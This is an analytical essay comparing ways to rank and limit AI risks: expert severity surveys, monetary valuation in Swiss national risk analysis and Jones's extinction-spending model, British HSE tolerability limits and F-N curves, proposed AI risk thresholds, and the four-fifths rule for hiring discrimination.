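Logarithmic bands do not solve this problem, because they work well for combining one probability with one size of harm but not for averaging over several possible outcomes. If a risk is equally likely to cost $10,000 or $100 million, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is $1 million, but the expected loss is about $50 million. The average level is closer to a typical outcome, so it gives little weight to the rare, enormous losses that make up most of the expected harm.

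With mitigations, the estimated probability of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue their own goals fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it must have been about 17% under business as usual. The figure for false information was lower, but false information made the top five and AI systems that pursue their own goals did not. Ranking by the probability of catastrophe would reverse their order. The choice of average moved a diffuse harm above a catastrophic tail risk, and an organisation that copied the top five into its register would not see that choice.

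The order within the top five risks means little, because their mean severities differ by at most 0.05 points and their confidence intervals for catastrophic harm all include values from 17% to 18%.

### Why overreliance ranked eighth and twentieth

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by mean severity.

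The researchers suggest this may be because experts chose risks outside their own field that were on their minds, or because they cared about things that the severity scale does not fully capture. Different people also answered the two questions, because only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance could rate its severity. The data are public, so one could check whether those 111 put overreliance among their top concerns less often than the other experts did.

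The scale probably explains at least part of the gap. The study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence, lost autonomy and weaker social ties, but none of the ten areas covers psychological harm or loss of skills. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates reported incidents, started from the same ten areas and added psychological harm and epistemic harm, meaning damage to people's knowledge and beliefs. Its makers warn that rating incidents one at a time still misses harms that build up over many events.

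The scale also does not measure reversibility. One panellist passed over probable risks that governments and companies were likely to bring under control, and chose overreliance because it develops quietly and would be very hard to undo. Much of that harm might come after 2030, when the five-year forecast ends. The researchers add that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the top level than a gradual social change.

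Overreliance may deserve its rank of twentieth, since it may do less damage in five years than most of the other risks. But the rank is an average across society, and an organisation may be far more exposed. The experts gave health care a median vulnerability of 4 out of 5 to overreliance, so a hospital that copied the global ranking into its own register would probably rank the risk too low. They also considered users and the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave most of the responsibility to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A hospital that listed itself as the risk's owner could therefore still depend on a developer to fix the problem.

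#### A public vote on AI risks

Members of the public gave overreliance more prominence in an earlier exercise. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) asked 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the US population, to vote on pairs of statements about making AI safe. The statement that ranked first out of 136 said that people should fully understand AI systems, because overreliance on something they do not understand is "a huge concern". Participants wrote all of the top five statements, including this one.

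That statement combines two ideas, and some people may have voted for it mainly because it mentions understanding. When the organisers grouped the statements, oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific type of risk, and misuse ranked highest among the specific types. The voters also didn't estimate probabilities or amounts of harm, so their votes can't be used to correct the experts' severity ranking.

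It did lead the organisers to ask AI companies to create tests for overreliance, such as measuring how often people believe a false claim from a language model compared with the same claim from a human. They also wanted longer studies of what happens to people's skills. OpenAI, which had agreed to consider and respond to the results, accepted that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. Such tests would give the owner of an overreliance entry better evidence than a panel's impressions.

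### How far to trust the percentages

Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so each risk had a different panel, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but differences between risks' ratings may partly reflect who rated them. People may specialise in a risk because it worries them, and those who were more worried may also have been more willing to take part. Only about 20% of the 826 people with trackable invitations completed the survey.

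An average can also hide sharp disagreement. A panel's average is 10% whether every expert says 10% or a quarter say 40% and the rest say zero. The researchers report that experts differed most on the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents.

The lowest figures are suspicious too. The experts' ratings put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks, even with mitigations. That includes harm to AI systems, although none of the ten areas covers such harm and several experts said they did not know how to rate it. Part of that 5% may come from the format, since people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each.

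It would also be a mistake to combine the figures into an overall chance of catastrophe. The researchers warn against this because they did not ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation assumes the risks are independent.

Forecasters give much lower probabilities than the experts, but for a much stricter definition of catastrophe. The forecasting tournaments that the researchers cite put the probability of an AI catastrophe killing about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The researchers also describe their results as within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. The platform question they cite asks about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is a far lower threshold for deaths than on the experts'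 scale and a higher one for money. Neither comparison shows how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from differences between experts and forecasters. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best generalist forecasters do.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. It describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and cautions that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it, so the difference between 9% and 11% matters little. The larger estimates leave more room for error. Even if the estimate for dangerous capabilities were cut tenfold, the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 would be about 2%.

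## Money as a common unit in the Swiss national risk analysis and a cost-benefit study of AI

The expert panel's severity scale implied a value of about $1 million per casualty at one level and $100,000 per death at another. An organisation can avoid this inconsistency by converting every harm into a common unit, usually money, at a stated rate. It can then add up deaths, illnesses and financial losses and compare the total with the cost of preventing them.

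The most important price is usually the value of a statistical life. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or from the extra wages they will accept for small increases. It does not measure the worth of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use a similar value.

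The calculation also works in reverse. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from this line:

$10 million × 1% = $100,000

Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000). The sum is large partly because it buys a better chance of perhaps 40 more years of life. But the $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks. Applying it to a 1% risk assumes that people would pay 1,000 times as much to remove that risk as to remove a risk of one in 100,000, and many of them could not afford to.

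A health ministry might prefer to count healthy life-years lost. This measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, weighted by how bad the illness is. Dying with 40 healthy years ahead counts as 40 years lost, and living for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.1 counts as one. The choice of unit can change a ranking, because the death of an 80-year-old counts the same as that of a 20-year-old at a fixed price per life but much less in life-years.

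Other harms have no market price and no obvious equivalent in years of life. Economists value these by surveying people about what they would pay to avoid the damage, inferring a price from behaviour (such as the discount on houses near an airport), or using the cost of repair.

### How Switzerland converts disasters into francs

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection uses prices of this kind to compare 44 hazards, including earthquakes, pandemics and power cuts. Its *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) describes the procedure. For each hazard, the office writes one detailed scenario of "major" intensity, meaning a serious but plausible event of national significance. Six to 25 experts then meet to estimate how often the event would happen and how much damage it would do on 12 indicators.

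| Area | Indicator | Price in Swiss francs (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Deaths | 7.4 million each |
| | Injuries and illnesses, including mental illness | 500,000 if life-threatening, 50,000 if serious, 1,500 if minor |
| | People who need assistance | 250 per person per day |
| Environment | Ecosystem damage | 330,000 per square kilometre per year |
| Economy | Lost assets and response costs | Face value |
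| | Lost economic output | Face value |
| Society | Supply disruptions | 500 per person per day for essentials, less for other goods |
| | Disruption of public order and security | 500 per person per day |
| | Violation of Swiss territory | 870 million to 87 billion, by severity class |
| | Damage to cultural heritage | 27 million to 87 billion, by severity class |
| | Damage to national reputation | 27 million to 87 billion, by severity class |
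| | Loss of public confidence in government | 27 million to 87 billion, by severity class |

The office describes these prices as roughly what society would pay to avoid one more unit of damage. The price of a death comes from a study of willingness to pay, but the office says its weights for different kinds of supply disruption have no scientific basis.

Experts count only the damage the event adds. For a heatwave, for example, they subtract the dehydration deaths expected in a normal summer. This rule would have helped the panellist who wanted to know which deaths to attribute to a biased formula for kidney function.

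The last four indicators have no natural unit, so the office takes their monetary values from the scale for lost assets. Experts choose a severity class from a written description, and the method assigns it the average financial loss for that class. A loss of confidence in government costs CHF 27 million if it lasts a few days and CHF 27 billion if it lasts several months. A lasting or even irreversible loss costs CHF 87 billion, the same as about 12,000 deaths. The method therefore treats a lasting loss of confidence as only about three times as bad as one that lasts several months. That ratio comes from the spacing of the financial scale, and few people seem likely to choose it if asked directly.

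Adding up the damage across the 12 indicators and dividing by the number of years between events gives an expected loss per year. The Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz's *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026) gives the full results in German. A pandemic ranks first, at about CHF 8.8 billion a year. In the scenario, a new pathogen infects a quarter of the population and kills 0.4% of those infected. In a country of about nine million people, that means 9,000 deaths, valued at CHF 67 billion. Illness, shortages and economic losses bring the total damage to between CHF 100 billion and CHF 300 billion. A major earthquake falls in the same damage range, but the experts expect one only every 1,200 years, compared with every 30 years for the pandemic, so its expected loss is about CHF 130 million a year.

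#### Extra weight for very large events

Many people think that one disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 separate accidents with one death each. The office considers this a social norm and tells readers to consider it when interpreting the results. Its published prices do not give large disasters extra weight, although the method report briefly mentions "risk aversion factors". An earlier Swiss analysis by the Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz did add such a weight, multiplying the expected losses by 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 as events got larger.

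Such multipliers can easily change a ranking. A major power cut currently has an expected loss of about CHF 260 million a year, twice that of the earthquake. If the earthquake were one step higher than the power cut on the old scale, its weighted loss would be about one and a half times that of the power cut.

#### Where AI would fit

None of the 44 hazards in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) is an AI risk. The office treats AI as a trend that could alter other hazards. For example, automation could make power grids and other critical infrastructure more resilient, but also more exposed to system-wide failures and cyberattacks. The Center for Security Studies' *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024), a study that feeds into the analysis, likewise lists "big data and artificial intelligence" among its 12 trends.

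The two AI risks from the start of this register would both be hard to add to the Swiss analysis. It leaves out everyday risks such as household accidents. The office accepts that frequent small events can add up to high costs, but considers them of little relevance to civil protection. It would probably exclude bad medical advice from chatbots for the same reason, however many people the advice killed.

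Two other parts of the office's method would complicate ranking an AI-assisted pandemic. First, the office does not estimate probabilities for deliberate attacks, because attackers are unpredictable and there are few past cases. It rates their plausibility from 1 to 5, based on intelligence, past events and feasibility, and puts them on a separate chart. An attack therefore has an estimated damage in francs but no expected loss, so nobody can rank it against a natural pandemic. Second, the office outlines an "extreme" scenario for each hazard but scores only the major one, arguing that very rare and extreme events could strongly influence priorities without helping anyone to plan.

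Even if the office scored extreme events, its scales could understate them. Experts may give an exact death toll or choose one of eight classes, and the top class, for more than 10,000 deaths, counts as 17,000. If they chose that class for a pandemic that killed a million people in Switzerland, the deaths would be valued at CHF 126 billion instead of the CHF 7.4 trillion implied by the price per death.

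Slow-moving harms are more likely to be included. One of the 44 scenarios is the spread of an invasive plant, and the office counts damage over decades where necessary. The description of lost public confidence mentions fake news on social media. The office could therefore put a price on a gradual decline in public debate, but only if someone first wrote a scenario for it serious enough to count as a national emergency.

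### Jones's estimate of what to spend on extinction risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, puts a price on only one harm, AI killing everyone. He does this to work out how much income a society should give up to make that catastrophe less likely, whereas the Swiss office wants to compare hazards.

In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. After a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it does not, and the survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. If x is the amount spent, the remaining risk of extinction is:

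δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. The exponential term means that each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. The person should keep spending until the next dollar would be worth more as consumption.

Jones's main assumptions are a 1% risk of extinction, of which spending could remove at most half, and a value of life of $10 million. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The calculation gives no weight to people not yet born. With these inputs, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

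The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
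| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending does not always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, society can stop spending sooner. If it would eliminate only 20%, much of the spending is not worth the sacrifice.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was best to spend at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and nothing in 33.1%, mainly those in which the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

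However, these shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000, but it lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause appears to be that the equation for the best level of spending includes the risk reduction from all ten years but the cost of only one.

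Counting all ten years of costs lowers the recommended spending in the baseline case to zero. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two medians Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the recommended spending would be about 8% of GDP a year. Large spending can therefore still be justified after the correction, but the case for it depends more on the probability of extinction than the published table suggests. The figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract of the later book chapter, Jones still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

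The model includes only two effects of AI, greater wealth and human extinction. It leaves out diffuse harms such as fraud, discrimination and dependence on chatbots. This is reasonable in a paper about extinction, but it would be a problem if a government took the recommended budget as its budget for AI risk in general.

### Harms without an agreed price

Some diffuse harms are easy to convert into money. The Swiss prices would cover deaths and illnesses caused by bad medical advice, and losses from AI-enabled fraud are already measured in money. Unfair treatment, lost autonomy and damage to democratic debate are much harder to convert. The only related Swiss indicator is public confidence in government. The office chose its indicators partly based on the goods that the Swiss constitution protects, but it does not cite Article 8, which prohibits discrimination.

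Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 qualified women, who each lose $5,000 in wages before they find other work. The priced harm is $50 million. The women were also treated unfairly, but unless the analysis puts a price on that, the total is the same as if the software had rejected 10,000 people at random.

The argument for setting a price anyway is that leaving a harm out of a sum has the same effect as pricing it at zero. Governments also implicitly price such harms whenever they decide how much to spend on preventing them. An explicit figure, even a rough one, lets critics see the assumption and argue for a different one. For example, the Swiss price for lost confidence is crude, but anyone who thinks permanent distrust is worse than 12,000 deaths can find the number and object to it.

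One practical objection is that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so surveys would tend to produce a lower price for discrimination against poor people than for the same discrimination against rich people. Analysts can correct for this by using one price for everyone, as governments generally do for deaths.

The deeper objection is that some rights should not be traded for money at all. If the hiring software saved the company $60 million, weighing costs against benefits would favour keeping it. Putting a higher price on unfair treatment would only raise the amount the company had to save before discrimination became acceptable. People who hold this view want a rule against discrimination that applies however large the net benefit.

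I find no need to choose one approach for every decision, as a price and a prohibition can answer different questions.

A government can ban discriminatory software outright and still use prices to decide which of two auditing schemes would prevent more harm for the same money.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Adding up harms in money can also fail for catastrophic risks. Without a cap on severity, extinction tops a ministry's list at almost any probability. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected loss from some catastrophes may even be infinite.

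The argument depends on fat tails, in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a 1% chance, and each loss ten times larger is ten times less likely. Each tenfold increase adds another $10 million to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as larger losses are included. With a thin tail, such as the bell curve's, the probabilities fall so quickly that the largest losses add almost nothing.

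Weitzman's "dismal theorem" applies this idea to society's total consumption. With few past observations, nobody knows how variable the outcomes are, and allowing for that uncertainty makes the tail fat. In standard economic models, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that society should give up almost all its current consumption to secure a little in the worst futures. Analysts can make the answer finite by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, for example with something like a value of a statistical life for all of civilisation, but the result then depends heavily on that limit.

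The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls to zero. He objected that the second condition implies people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid even an infinitesimal chance of losing everything. But people accept small risks of death for modest benefits, such as when they drive to a restaurant.

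Nordhaus convincingly rebuts the claim that the sum must be infinite. The practical difficulty remains, because a finite sum can still depend almost entirely on a tail that nobody can measure. Jones's model keeps the sum finite by giving each life a fixed value and leaving out future generations. Including just one future generation nearly doubles the recommended spending, and including thousands would raise the value at stake far more.

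### Ranking actions by harm prevented per dollar

The main advantage of a common unit is that it lets an organisation rank actions against very different harms by how much harm each prevents per dollar.

Suppose a ministry values a life at $10 million and can fund any of three projects, each costing $10 million. The pandemic and medical advice are the ministry's earlier entries, with 10,000 and 360 expected deaths a year. The fraud figure and the projects' effects are invented.

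| Risk | Expected harm per year | Effect of the project | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | $100 billion | Cuts the annual probability from 0.5% to 0.499%, or 20 expected deaths | $20 |
| AI-enabled fraud | $20 billion | Prevents $150 million of losses | $15 |
| Medical advice | $3.6 billion | Prevents 30 expected deaths | $30 |

Medical advice is the smallest of the three risks but has the best project. All three projects are worth funding if the ministry has $30 million, but with only $10 million it should start with medical advice.

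The order can change as money is spent, because the cheapest improvements usually come first. In Switzerland, compulsory stockpiles keep the damage from oil shortages low, and new emergency plans have reduced the expected damage from a long electricity shortage, although such a shortage remains the country's second-largest risk. The Swiss ranking shows the risk left after such measures. To decide what to do next, officials would also need to know how much another million francs could reduce each risk.

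The ranking per dollar leaves out any harm the ministry has not priced. A $10 million audit of hiring software that prevented $50 million in lost wages would return $5 per dollar and rank last. It would rank above the fraud project only if the ministry valued the unfair treatment the audit prevented at more than $100 million, or $10,000 for each of the 10,000 women.

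## British industrial-safety limits and their proposed use for AI

A ministry could also stop ranking its risks in a single list and instead set a limit for each kind of risk. The hiring-software audit ranked last on priced harm per dollar, but it would go ahead if the software exceeded the limit for discrimination, regardless of what the other projects returned. Such limits are called tolerance criteria, and British regulators have used them for industrial safety for decades.

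### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks into three regions. HSE would normally rule out an activity in the unacceptable region, however large its benefits. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life. The tolerable region lies between these two and covers risks that people accept in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity. The organisation responsible must assess these risks properly, review them periodically and keep them as low as reasonably practicable.

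For one person's yearly risk of death, HSE suggests these boundaries:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

HSE treats the figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice, because most British industries do much better.

Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a company must do what is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The company may therefore have to spend more than the benefit is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested limit of 10 times the benefit. A site close to the unacceptable region might therefore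 have to spend up to £16.5 million to prevent one expected death. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its general guidelines for inspectors on this duty but did not intend to change the framework's principles, on which it says it still relies.

The framework prohibits risks above an upper limit, which HSE bases on the idea that everyone has a right to some minimum level of protection. Below that limit, HSE mainly weighs costs against benefits.

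The limits for individuals do not depend on how many people face the risk. In the invented example of 150 million people who act on a chatbot's health advice, one in 100,000 dies each year, which is in the tolerable region but adds up to 1,500 deaths. If twice as many people acted on the advice, 3,000 would die each year and each person's risk would still be tolerable. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a Dutch university textbook, gives the similar example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through a technical fault. On average, the fault would kill one person a century if 1,000 people owned the car, and 100 people a year if 10 million did.

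The result also depends on whose risk the regulator measures. If all 1,500 deaths were among 5 million users with serious symptoms, each of those users would face an unacceptable risk of 3 in 10,000. HSE often assesses a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard, so that it doesn't overlook such a group by averaging. It also acts on risks that are low on average. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping safety checks.

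### The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people

Limits on individual risk are very lenient towards rare catastrophes. The ministry's pandemic scenario has a 0.5% annual chance of killing 2 million people. Averaged over a world population of 8 billion, that is an annual risk of death of about 1 in 800,000 per person, barely above the broadly acceptable level.

HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents. If an accident at a major industrial site could kill 50 or more people, HSE considers the risk intolerable when its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not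 suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. An AI-assisted pandemic differs even more from an accident at a chemical plant, so the criterion may not suit it either.

#### How an F-N curve works

Engineers use an F-N curve to compare the frequency of accidents of different sizes with a limit. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. F is cumulative, so an accident that kills 1,000 people also counts towards the frequency of accidents that kill at least 50.

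HSE's criterion is a single point on this graph. To turn it into a limit for accidents of every size, somebody has to choose how fast the permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises. TU Delft gives the general formula, which in simpler notation is:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets its slope. For a line through HSE's point, C is 0.01 if the slope is 1 and 0.5 if the slope is 2.

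Suppose a chemical plant could have three accidents: one that kills 10 people (a 1 in 2,000 chance each year), one that kills 100 (1 in 20,000) and one that kills 1,000 (1 in 200,000). The table compares the plant's risks with both lines.

| Deaths | Plant's frequency | Limit with a slope of 1 | Limit with a slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
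| 1,000 or more | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 5,000 or more | None | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

The plant passes with a slope of 1 but fails with a slope of 2, because an accident that kills 1,000 people is ten times as likely as the steeper limit allows. Both lines go through the same point at 50 deaths, so the steeper one is stricter about larger accidents but more lenient about smaller ones.

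#### The moral judgement in the slope

With a slope of 1, an accident that kills 100 times as many people has to be 100 times rarer, so a death counts the same whether the person dies alone or with thousands of others. A plant exactly on the line would cause as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 5,000 to 50,000 people as from accidents that kill 50 to 500.

With a slope of 2, the larger accident has to be 10,000 times rarer, and the plant can cause only a hundredth as many expected deaths from the larger accidents as from the smaller ones. This reflects the social norm the Swiss office described, that deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number of separate deaths. One reason for this norm is that a disaster can also destroy a community or overwhelm its hospitals. But a regulator who gives large accidents this extra weight may spend money preventing one death in a disaster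 when the same money could have prevented several in small accidents.

Regulators have not settled whether large accidents should get extra weight. HSE's withdrawn guidance extended the 50-death point into a line with a slope of 1, and noted that recent research had questioned the extra weight. The Netherlands uses a slope of 2 for industrial sites. Its line allows an accident with 50 or more deaths only once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's criterion. Dutch authorities can still approve a site above the line if they justify it. However, *How safe is safe enough?* notes that Dutch cost-benefit analyses of flood defences count every death equally.

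Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that criterion FN-lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They would instead minimise the average harm from accidents. In an invented example, plant A has one possible accident, which would kill 1,000 people, with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 a year. Plant B has four, which would kill 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, with annual frequencies of 1 in 125, 1 in 1,250, 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 125,000. With a slope of 1, plant A fails and plant B passes, even though plant B has more expected deaths (0.032 a year compared with 0.02).

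The ministry's pandemic risk exceeds the limit with either slope. At 0.5% a year, its probability is 25 times the limit even for an accident that kills 50 people. The slope affects how far that probability would have to fall, because the limit for 2 million deaths is 1 in 200 million a year with a slope of 1 and 1 in 8 trillion with a slope of 2. Nobody could demonstrate that a pandemic was that unlikely, so a limit this strict would amount to a ban on any activity that could cause one.

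### Proposed limits for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose limits like those of Britain's Health and Safety Executive for the most capable AI models. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given amount of harm, from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds because testing a model's abilities is much easier than estimating the deaths it could cause.

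Under the proposal, companies would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how an AI system could cause the harm, and then works out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. For example, suppose a government lets AI add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The biosecurity specialists' median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain capabilities. Before releasing a model with those capabilities, a company would need safeguards that removed more than 90% of that 1.2-point increase.

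The example limits the increase in risk because the total was already too high. With a slope of 1, HSE's criterion would allow an epidemic of this size once in 10 million years. The specialists' forecast without the new capabilities was 30,000 times higher. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the increase when AI adds to an existing danger, but acknowledge that it is often unclear what to compare the new model with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that companies use different baselines, including their competitors' models. Each release could then add only a little risk while the total kept growing.

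Copying a limit from another industry does not settle how strict the limit for AI should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, since its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry.

The total risk a limit allows also depends on what the limit covers. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. A company that split one AI risk into ten parts and applied the full limit to each could accept ten times as much risk. Total risk could also reach ten times the limit if ten companies each used all of it.

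Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are unreliable. If a model exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. These requirements are much weaker than those for risks in HSE's unacceptable region, but a strict rule based on a poor estimate could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

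*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more kinds of harm. A 2024 draft defined intolerable risks from malicious use only. After workshops and other feedback, the researchers added harms that build up across society, and the 2025 version includes discrimination, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption. It recommends consulting widely on where to set limits and adding safety margins to allow for uncertainty. It makes recommendations on some specific outcomes but says it does not draw explicit red lines.

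#### What AI companies have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI review first published in December 2025 and later revised, found that none of 12 companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but gave none for loss of control over an AI system. Neither company's limit can be plotted on an F-N graph without a frequency.

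The reviewers scored published commitments, so a company could have stricter private limits. They note in the revised version that their scores do not cover the new policy Anthropic released in February 2026. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies still relied mostly on capability thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must set criteria for accepting certain risks.

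### Limits for harms without a single event

The chatbot's 1,500 deaths would never breach HSE's criterion for large accidents, because they happen one at a time. A faulty update that killed 60 people in a month might count as a single accident, but deaths from the chatbot's ordinary bad advice would not, however frequent they were. An F-N curve counts only deaths, so it cannot show lost trust or discrimination, which need not kill anyone. It also cannot show the expert panel's probabilities of catastrophe, which include financial and political damage.

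Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to start with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but should not neglect discrimination and disinformation, which first need suitable ways to measure them. One way they suggest to keep a limit manageable is to count only direct harm, which would leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, because testing a model's performance may not reveal those risks.

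#### Limits on exposure

HSE already had a way to limit slow harm without estimating how many people it would kill. For dangerous substances in workplace air, the 2001 document describes limits on the average concentration, typically over eight hours or 15 minutes. If scientists could identify a level with no observed harm, regulators applied a safety factor to it to set the limit. If there was no known safe level, as with some causes of cancer, they set the limit at what was reasonably practicable for the work where exposure was hardest to control. Employers then had to reduce exposure below that limit if they reasonably could.

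A health regulator could similarly require, for example, that a chatbot recommend emergency care in at least 999 of every 1,000 test conversations about heart attack symptoms. The regulator would not need to estimate deaths, and the company could check compliance before release. A limit for emotional dependence would be harder to set, because nobody knows how much use is harmful or for whom. Hours of use would be easy to measure, but a lonely person who is becoming more isolated could spend as many hours with a chatbot as someone who is learning a language.

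#### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a limit for discrimination in hiring. They generally treat a selection process as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a company's software shortlists 300 men and 210 women:

- The selection rate is 30% for men and 21% for women.
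- The ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7, which is below 0.8.
- If the software still shortlisted 300 men, it would have to shortlist at least 240 women to pass.

The rule can be applied without putting a monetary value on unfair treatment or estimating the probability of a disaster. Like HSE's limits on individual risk, it doesn't account for scale, so the ratio is 0.7 whether 2,000 or 2 million people apply. If 100 employers used the same software and each had a ratio of 0.81, all of them would pass, even if the software rejected the same women every time.

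A company can also pass without helping anyone, since keeping the 210 women and cutting the number of men to 262 would raise the ratio to just above 0.8. In small groups, one decision can change the result. With ten applicants of each sex, shortlisting three men and two women gives a ratio of 0.67, but shortlisting one more woman would raise it to 1. The agencies' guidelines therefore allow for sample size and statistical significance.

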